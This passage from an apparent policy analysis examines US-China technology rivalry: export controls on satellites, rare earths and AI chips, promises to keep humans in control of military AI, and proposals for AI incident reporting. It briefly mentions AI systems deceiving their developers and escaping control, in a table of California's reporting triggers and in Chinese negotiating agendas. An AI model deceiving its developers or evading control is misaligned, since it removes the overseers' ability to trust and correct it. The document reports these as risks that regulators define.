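None of these demands seems to have produced a new self-reliance programme on its own. Beijing mostly evaded them.

### Denial of satellites, supercomputer chips and rare earths

The link with self-reliance is clearer when a government withholds supplies, although the country that builds the substitute isn't always the target. In the 1990s two American companies helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress worried that the advice would improve Chinese missiles. From March 1999 it placed commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. The rules also covered foreign satellites with controlled American parts, so their owners could no longer easily launch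 them on cheap Chinese rockets.

The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without such parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free". The substitute therefore came from a US ally, and China, the target of the restrictions, bought it. Chinese rockets launched several of the satellites, including Chinasat 6B in 2007. American manufacturers lost customers in Europe and Asia who wanted to avoid the paperwork and the risk of a refusal.

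The ITAR-free satellites were less independent of American parts than their makers had advertised. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges of exporting controlled parts without licences. Some of those parts had gone into the satellites, and Thales Alenia ended the line. The following year the US government moved most commercial satellites back to milder export rules, though not for sales to China.

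The best-known Chinese example concerns supercomputers. In 2015 the US Commerce Department refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, because it believed the Chinese centres involved were doing nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors and was almost three times as fast. The refusal cannot have started the Sunway project, although many commentators concluded that it had backfired. The 14 months between the refusal and the unveiling were too short to design a processor and build such a machine around it, and an earlier Sunway computer had already used Chinese chips in 2011. The refusal may still have brought the project more money and attention.

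Denial has a similar effect when China is the supplier. In 2010 China sharply reduced its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and prices soared. In a 2025 study of patents, productivity and trade, the economist Laura Alfaro and three colleagues found that innovation and exports surged after the restrictions in the foreign industries that relied most on rare earths. This is stronger evidence than the supercomputer story, because the economists could compare industries that needed the metals with those that did not.

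Denying a country a supply can lead it to build a substitute industry, but cheap imports can later ruin that industry unless a government protects it. The American company Molycorp revived the Mountain Pass mine in California, but went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell again. When China introduced new export controls in April 2025, American manufacturers still depended on Chinese magnets. That July the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, the mine's new owner, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

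### Chip controls and the state of Chinese chipmaking

The largest current case began on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration required licences to sell China the strongest AI chips and many of the machines used to make them. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, tightened the rules, saying it wanted to keep China from acquiring critical technologies for its armed forces. The new rules also covered slightly weaker chips that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed to comply with the first ones. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

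Chinese chipmaking has grown since then, but it was growing before:

| Measure | Before the controls | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| National chip investment fund | 139 billion yuan (2014); 204 billion yuan (2019) | 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion (2024) |
| Chips produced in China in a year | 102 billion (2014); 359 billion (2021) | 451 billion (2024) |
| Advanced manufacturing | Small numbers of chips of the 7-nanometre class (by mid-2022) | Similar chips in Huawei's phones (2023) and AI processors |

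Output rose by about 20 percent a year between 2014 and 2021, and by about 8 percent a year between 2021 and 2024. By this measure, production did not speed up after October 2022. But world demand slumped that year, and the count includes billions of simple chips for household appliances, so figures for AI chips would be more useful. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese products made up more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in the Chinese market in 2025. Nvidia had dominated that market until the controls removed its best products, so the percentage shows that Chinese firms filled a gap, but not that their chips are as good or that there are enough of them.

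### The "addicted" remark

In 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave Beijing a reason to refuse chips that Washington was willing to sell. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened processor, to satisfy the 2023 export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Lutnick then said on CNBC that the United States was not selling China its best chip, or even its third best, and wanted to sell just enough that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* notes that the word "addicted" has cultural undertones in China. Britain fought two wars there in the nineteenth century that protected its merchants' opium trade.

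The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting. According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the industry ministry then pressed companies harder to use Chinese chips.

This would be close to an ideal test of face if Beijing had had no other motives, because Lutnick's remark publicly treated China as a customer for leftovers without changing the chip or its price. But American politicians had been discussing back doors and "kill switches" in exported chips, and Chinese officials had questioned whether Nvidia's products were safe (Fortune, 2025). The Cyberspace Administration had summoned Nvidia over this at the end of July. The government also wanted customers for Huawei and had been trying for years to move away from foreign chips.

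The insult does not seem to have been decisive, because Washington offered a much better chip a few months later without a comparable insult, and Beijing restricted that one too. The insult may still have sped up the first restriction or made it easier to justify.

### From the H200 offer to the November 2026 rule

The better chip was Nvidia's H200. Trump discussed chip sales with Xi in South Korea in October 2025, and said in December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect by having officials judge each application on its merits instead of presuming that they should refuse it.

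The offer came with conditions. The Federal Register text limits a chip's shipments to China to half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chips must also pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering.

Beijing disliked these terms because, according to the Fudan analysis, accepting them could mean recognising Washington's authority to write the rules of the supply chain and letting it take a share of the money China spends on computing. By the six tests, an H200 sale scores 2 for authorship and symmetry, and at least 1 for rank and exposure. The analysis adds a material reason, that China would be building critical infrastructure on a supply that Washington could cut off. Trump said more bluntly in May 2026 that the Chinese had not approved purchases because "they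 want to develop their own".

Washington had by then approved sales to about ten Chinese companies. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing set up its own import licensing system. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first chips had arrived but that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

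*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong by early November while Beijing withheld permission for large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials were reportedly willing to let companies buy limited numbers for training AI models, but wanted them to use Chinese processors to run finished models. The companies wanted more H200s. A server with eight of them cost over 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October, about three times the price a year earlier.

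The size of the stockpile is doubtful. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, so either most of the stockpile came from other sales or the estimate is too high. The price of the servers is better evidence that Beijing was holding back a product its own firms badly wanted.

American policy then tightened again. On 12 November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an alleged affair with a woman whom reports described as a Chinese spy, which Beijing denied. Huang had spent months lobbying for the H200 sales. Four days later, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule against the use of American chips through data centres in other countries. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes its main terms:

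- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, except for data centres run by American companies.
- Overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China have 90 days to obtain an American licence, or they may lose access to future chips.
- Online retailers' and social media companies' systems are exempt.
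- The rule formally repeals a Biden-era regulation that would have rationed AI chips worldwide, and that the Trump administration had never enforced.

*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. Beijing promised countermeasures if necessary. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes a complaint about "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". But Xi kept the meeting in Shenzhen and, as Ng reported, went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had never done for a foreign leader. Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026) reports that American officials had said Trump would not raise Nvidia with Xi. Both leaders could therefore treat the rule as a matter for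 their officials. Still, the Commerce Department emphasized that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, so in the AI dialogue Chinese negotiators will discuss safety with Bessent, whose department helped cut their access to chips.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no plans to resume. Its interim chief gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The American licensing policy remains in place, but as of early December neither government was doing much to revive the trade. White House adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated, testified to a Senate committee on 3 December, and senators also planned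 to question Lutnick, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026). Overseas data centres have until mid-February 2027 to apply for their licences.

### Did the controls cause the self-reliance drive?

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. The government set up its national chip fund in 2014, and Made in China 2025 called for China to supply 70 percent of its own core components and materials by 2025. The drive also covered industries that the United States had not embargoed, including electric cars and batteries. China became the world's largest producer of both, so a state programme can succeed without an embargo to provoke it.

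US export controls may have drawn more Chinese companies into the effort to develop domestic chips. Before the controls, China's internet companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips, whatever officials wanted. Once they could no longer rely on Nvidia, they had a commercial reason to work with Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Washington had already banned American firms from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018. ZTE stopped most of its business within weeks, and other companies could see that the same might happen to them.

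Research that tries to isolate the effect has found mixed results. In 2024, Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and his colleagues reported that American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls also dropped Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover. Export controls therefore cut off more supply than the government intended, which enlarges the market for substitutes. Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had separated in different fields. Greater separation was associated with more patents in China, but also with lower productivity and market value for Chinese firms. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that denial makes a country both try harder and do worse.

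Chinese developers say that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output. In the Chinese state media article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), the industry expert Xiang Ligang says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for quite some time, and names the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, as a remaining bottleneck. The article also reports that China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, expanded its capacity by about a tenth in a year, and that Chinese chips can already handle much of the work of running finished models.

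The controls may therefore have slowed China's AI developers while strengthening its chip industry. The American debate is largely about which effect matters more, and the answer depends on the time frame. Nvidia's Huang argues that restrictions help Huawei by giving it a protected market, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both have commercial interests in the answer. Chinese experts cited in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) warn that new curbs will speed up domestic alternatives, but they too have an interest, since the Chinese government would like the curbs to end.

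Beijing's treatment of the H200 weakens Huang's argument. Selling chips can keep China dependent only if Beijing lets its companies buy them, and it mostly did not. The events of 2026 fit two explanations. The Chinese government may have protected its chipmakers in any case, or four years of controls may have convinced it that it could not trust the American supply, in which case the offer came too late.

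### What carries over to safety requests

A request to report accidents or test models does not take away anything a rival buys, so the evidence from chips and satellites mostly does not apply. A rival is more likely to respond as Beijing did to the trade demands, for example with evasion, vague promises and missed targets.

The evidence does apply when a rival could comply only by relying on foreign technology. For example, American lawmakers have proposed putting tracking devices in chips so that officials can find smuggled ones, and a safety agreement could use these devices to check what a data centre is doing. Chinese officials treated the idea as a back door. AI models raise the same problem. After Washington used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) called this power an effective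 kill switch that other countries would remember. Chinese authorities had tolerated the use of American models through foreign proxies, but they told users to remove Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance flaws.

Americans react to dependence in much the same way. MacCarthy notes that Airbnb, DoorDash and many American start-ups use Chinese open-weight models, and that officials in Washington were moving towards banning them for government agencies and companies. A Chinese request that American laboratories run Chinese testing software would probably fail for this reason, however good the software was. Either government could more easily accept a test that its own engineers had built to a shared specification.

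Self-reliance also weakens any threat behind a request. In the earlier example of a public threat, accepting a safety measure was worth −2 points to the rival government. If Washington threatens to cut off chips worth 3 points, refusing is worth −3, so the rival accepts. If domestic factories later replace two thirds of those chips, refusing is worth only −1, and the rival turns the measure down. An offer to sell chips in return for safety measures would also lose value. So if a government obtains a safety measure through its control over supplies, the rival needs some other reason to keep the measure in the long run.

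## Keeping humans in control of weapons

Neither the United States nor China needs the other's technology to keep a person in charge of its weapons. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also said that both countries should develop AI "in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary also included the nuclear agreement, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

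Two years later, the American and Chinese accounts differed. On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent described a broader promise on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, which he narrowed in the same sentence to "major military actions". The Chinese account that Xiong edited does not mention weapons or military decisions.

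| Account | What it covers | Who made the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Lima 2024, both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both presidents |
| Shenzhen 2026, Bessent | "Any" military decisions, then only "major" actions | Both presidents |
| Shenzhen 2026, Chinese state news agency | All AI, which should stay under human control | Nobody; Xi said what the two countries should do |

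Bessent may have been describing a private understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have presented Xi's general remark about human control as a military agreement. The Chinese summary uses the word "agreed" for a plan to stabilise relations, so it could have used the same word for AI.

The broadest version of Bessent's claim cannot be true. American and Chinese warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The promise must therefore concern "major" operations, but neither government has said which operations count as major. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

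### China's record on military AI declarations

China has signed one international text on military AI and declined several others. In February 2023, the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. More than 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a general call for responsible use. The US State Department launched its own declaration on military AI at the same summit. Dozens of governments later joined it, but China did not.

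At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action". It was more specific than the earlier text and called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. Asked why, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the delegation had explained China's own principles, and she pointed to the AI governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, but China and the United States did not.

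Beijing has also objected to the choice of forum. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, and China abstained. Chinese diplomats have long argued that the subject belongs in the expert talks under the 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Mantilla traced that convention's weak rules to great-power obstruction. The talks work by consensus, so China can block any result it dislikes.

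Both stated reasons concern who writes the rules, which fits the authorship test. They also fit the simpler explanation that China signs vague texts and avoids detailed ones.

Washington sought nearly the same nuclear promise from China in two ways. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. China did not accept, and in July it suspended arms control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan. Yet in November Xi affirmed the principle jointly with Biden. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, this followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear talks.

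The Lima statement did not require Xi to join an American, British and French declaration, but it was also narrower. The three allies had promised human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so both countries remain free to use AI in the warning systems a president relies on to know whether an attack is under way. China may have found the narrower promise easier to accept for military reasons.

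### Why both governments could accept the promise

Biden and Xi could agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons mainly because both already held that position. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Leaders have a selfish reason to keep control, because a machine that can launch missiles by itself takes power away from them. China's leadership is especially unlikely to want that, since the Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces itself.

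The promise of human control also did not change the military ranking of the two countries, because it applies in the same way to an arsenal of any size. In 2024 the United States had about 3,700 nuclear warheads in its stockpile and China had about 600. A limit on warheads would have had to preserve, reduce or eliminate that difference, and Beijing has long said that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first.

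Some of the Lima wording had already appeared in Chinese documents. A position paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2021 called on major countries to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner, and Xi's 2023 initiative used the same phrase. Beijing could therefore present the military passage as American acceptance of a Chinese principle. The White House could tell its own public that the two countries had made the nuclear statement for the first time, and it did so in a briefing published by The American Presidency Project.

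The six tests give these scores for Beijing:

| Request | Rank | Authorship | Symmetry | Publicity | Reversibility | Exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the allies' nuclear declaration, May 2024 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Endorse the Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Shenzhen promise as Bessent described it, 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

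The scores fit China's different responses to the allies' declaration and the Lima statement, but they do not explain why China refused the Seoul blueprint, which has the same score as the Lima statement. A better explanation is that the blueprint is more detailed, which counts under material cost.

Shenzhen scores higher than Lima only because of publicity. Bessent presented the promise on American television as a major achievement of Trump's trip, and in the same interview he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to stay ahead. Beijing had little reason to repeat that version. Washington's scores would be almost as low as Beijing's, since the promise applies equally to both countries and doesn't require admitting foreigners to American command posts.

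### The Chinese cargo ship

An episode from the spring of 2026 shows how little protection a human decision-maker may provide. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a false intelligence report, written with the help of AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the US military during the war with Iran.

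Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the steps that CNN's sources described:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo list.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format made it look reliable.
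4. The military prepared to stop the ship. Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the evidence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report had "almost started a war", according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). That is one anonymous person's judgement, and boarding the ship might not have led to fighting. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. When reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the matter, its spokesperson claimed not to know about it, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). This reply meant Beijing did not have to demand an apology a few days before Xi's visit to Washington.

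A boarding would have been humiliating for China, partly because something similar had happened before. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese freighter Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited in and around the Gulf for more than three weeks until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia. The inspectors found no such chemicals, and Washington refused to apologise. American intelligence made that mistake without AI, but AI can produce false alarms about Chinese ships faster and in a convincing form.

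The 2026 operation would not have broken either promise. Nobody was considering nuclear weapons, so the Lima statement did not apply. Bessent's version requires a human to be involved, and humans were involved at every step, from the analyst who asked the question to the officers who planned the boarding and the commanders who sent the aircraft. But they were acting on a false belief that came from a machine. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises the same concern about the Lima statement, arguing that AI in nuclear command systems may make leaders too confident in faulty information.

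The episode also supports human control, since people noticed the error. Their crucial step was going back to the underlying intelligence before acting. A promise to do this whenever AI has contributed to a report would have addressed the mistake directly. According to Schuler, CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations had no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Each government could require this check of its own forces without having to show the other its intelligence.

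### A promise that nobody can check

The Lima statement complicates the advice that concessions between rivals should be small and checkable. It is a small concession, and its principle outlived a change of president in Washington even though neither side can check compliance. An inspector would have to study the software and procedures that turn a president's order into a launch, which are among both countries' best-kept secrets. Even a complete inspection could be out of date the next day, because engineers can change the software.

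The statement has probably lasted because it constrains little, as critics of shallow agreements would expect. Coe and Vaynman's formula leads to the same conclusion, because a promise to give up something of little value needs no monitoring, and an automated nuclear launch system is probably worth little to a leader who wants to keep control. But such a system could stay hidden even when finished, which would make cheating safer than the formula assumes.

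Leaders could be more tempted to automate launch decisions if they feared that an enemy might kill them before they could respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership. Its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to officers in a bunker.

Militaries are already strongly tempted to let conventional weapons operate without human control. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, so developers have built drones that can finish an attack alone. A broad promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would therefore demand much more than the Lima statement, and neither side could easily detect a violation. The Pentagon is meanwhile moving towards more automation. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a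 strategy for an "AI-first" force that includes using AI for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Officials told CNN that the United States could not risk falling behind in case it one day had to fight China.

Critics can fairly call the existing promises empty. The promises commit both governments only to continue what they were doing, do not specify what happens after a violation, and leave "control" and "involved" undefined. A person with thirty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision, but may have no real chance to question it.

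Sullivan called the principle "a good place to start". The promises may help people inside each government. An officer who objects to automating part of the launch procedure can now cite the president's words. A leader who openly abandoned the principle would also suffer politically for breaking a public promise, although one who did so in secret would not. After China joined the United States, Britain and France in making such a commitment, Russia was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had not.

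A similar statement from the Cold War gives some idea of what to expect. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The declaration contained no commitments that anyone could verify, but two years later they signed the INF Treaty. In January 2022 the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated the declaration. Less than two months later Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert. The declaration was useful when both leaders already wanted to reduce the danger, but it did not restrain a leader who saw an advantage in nuclear threats.

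The Lima statement therefore has modest value as a norm. The Shenzhen promise has less, because China's published account of the meeting does not mention it. A joint sentence defining "major" operations would make it harder for either side to deny what it had agreed to. Trump and Xi could issue one in mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

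## Reporting serious AI incidents

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake. A warning about an AI accident does, because the government that sends it has to tell a rival that something has gone wrong at home. How much it admits depends on which of four measures it has accepted, all of which go by the name of incident reporting:

- Emergency warning: a government can call the other when an AI system is causing danger, and decides for itself whether to call.
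- Duty to notify: a government must report every event above an agreed threshold, by a deadline.
- Routine exchange: officials meet regularly and describe past accidents, leaving out the names of companies and models.
- Joint investigation: experts from both countries examine what went wrong, using the developer's records.

An emergency warning admits only that there is a problem. A duty to notify also lets the rival ask whether the government has kept its word. Routine exchange covers accidents that the rival would never have heard of, and over time it shows where a country's developers are weak. A joint investigation ends with a finding about who was at fault, and foreigners help to write it. The six tests give these scores for whichever government has to supply the information:

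| Request | Rank | Authorship | Symmetry | Publicity | Reversibility | Exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency warning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Duty to notify | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Routine exchange | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Joint investigation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The order of the two middle rows is debatable. Old cases with the names removed don't embarrass anyone in particular, so a government might rather exchange a dozen of them than send one urgent notice under its own name.

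The United States and China already investigate some air crashes together. When a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators took part because Boeing had built the plane, and their laboratory in Washington read its flight recorders. An international convention made their participation routine, but it did not prevent American officials from telling the Wall Street Journal within two months that someone in the cockpit had probably crashed the plane on purpose. Three years after the crash, the Chinese regulator had still not published a final report and said that releasing one could endanger national security.

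### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The September agreement covers only the emergency warning. On 20 September, Bessent gave He Lifeng the American proposal for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented it as a line of communication rather than a treaty. The Chinese account of the talks listed AI as a subject but did not address the proposal.

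Less than a week later, both governments announced the channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) covers it in one sentence that mentions neither national security nor an American proposal, so Chinese readers saw a joint agreement. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so an accident with a military AI system might be reported through a military line instead.

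Bessent added a little in New York on 10 November. In the prepared text, as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises it, either nation should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, covered the same speech for the Chinese state news agency and mentioned the dialogue but not the channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements left most of the working details open:

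| Detail | What is public |
|---|---|
| Threshold | "Serious" incidents, in Bessent's words; events that threaten national security, in the American proposal |
| Staffing | Nothing |
| Deadline | "Promptly" |
| Follow-up | Nothing |

The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have filled these gaps. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that the Chinese account contained a general promise of more cooperation on AI.

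The phrase about each side's own models causes another problem, because Washington would probably send more notices than Beijing. American companies mostly run their strongest models on computers they control, so they can see when one misbehaves. Most Chinese models are open-weight. If a criminal in Brazil downloads one and it attacks an American bank, neither the developer nor Beijing may know, and it is unclear whether China would still be responsible for reporting it.

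### Who decides what is serious

The fullest public agenda for the channel comes from the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, laid it out after the September summit. The account is affiliated with China's state broadcaster and often airs official thinking on relations with the United States, though it does not speak for the government. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told it that time had been short in September and that both sides had left the specifics for November. Its agenda has three parts:

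1. Define the risks together, including what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control.
2. Settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report.
3. Place AI governance in a broader framework in which China takes full part and more countries have a voice.

This would create a duty to notify, with consequences for failing to do so, which is more than Bessent has described. According to the account, nobody can build a record of cases without notices, or learn how the risks develop without cases.

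The two versions differ over who decides which incidents are serious. Under the American proposal, each government could presumably decide for itself what threatens national security. A government would lose little face by accepting this, but it could call almost any incident minor. If the country receiving the warnings could decide, the sender would have to answer to its rival's judgement, which neither government is likely to accept. A jointly written list avoids both problems but requires a long negotiation over words such as "control".

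Specialists disagree about whether to negotiate that list before using the channel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing body modelled on the two countries' maritime talks. It would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and hold consultations after an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would start with "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Officials would discuss a few incidents, some already public, and work out detailed requirements later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the same event as Chan, hoped for a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders.

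Chan's order seems right for an emergency warning, since a government can make an unnecessary call without much harm. But a duty to notify needs a definition of reportable incidents first, or the two sides will argue about which events counted.

Sheehan's phrase also suggests a simpler threshold. The two governments could agree to report whenever an AI system run from one country enters computers in the other without permission. They would not have to agree on what "serious" means, and each could check a report against its own records.

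### What companies already have to report at home

Accepting a duty costs less face if a government already imposes it on its own companies, because it can tell the public that nothing has changed except the list of recipients. China, California and the European Union all have reporting duties in force:

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, since November 2025 | Anyone who operates a network in China | Among other triggers, a leak of data on more than 1 million people, or direct losses above 5 million yuan | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |
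| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Injury or death from a loss of control or from theft of weights; catastrophic harm; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU | Deaths, other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious security breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

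China's deadlines are by far the shortest. They apply to damage on a network, whatever caused it, so Beijing learns quickly when an AI system has hit a Chinese target but not when a Chinese model has misbehaved abroad. The Chinese government does treat loss of control as a separate risk. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported in November that two ministries had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly because the technology could escape control. If Beijing adopts the list, officials may have to check that a technical account of an accident doesn't disclose a controlled technology.

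California's SB 53 sends reports to the state's emergency services office, but no federal law requires AI developers to report accidents to Washington. Without such a requirement, Bessent can't be sure of hearing about an accident quickly enough to pass the news on. Most large American developers have signed the European code, so in some cases Brussels would have a stronger claim to a report than the White House.

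California could help with routine exchange. From January 2027, its emergency services office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives. Officials from both countries could discuss that summary without either government handing over anything secret. Jerry McNerney, a state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try cooperating with China first while the federal government moved slowly. The state has already signed climate policy agreements with Chinese ministries. But the Trump administration would probably resent a state conducting its own AI diplomacy, so Washington could lose more face this way than it saves.

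### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

A treaty already requires governments to warn one another about dangerous accidents. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told the world nothing until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Western leaders meeting in Tokyo publicly demanded information. On 14 May Gorbachev went on television, accused the West of spreading "a mountain of lies", and in the same speech proposed an international system for prompt warnings.

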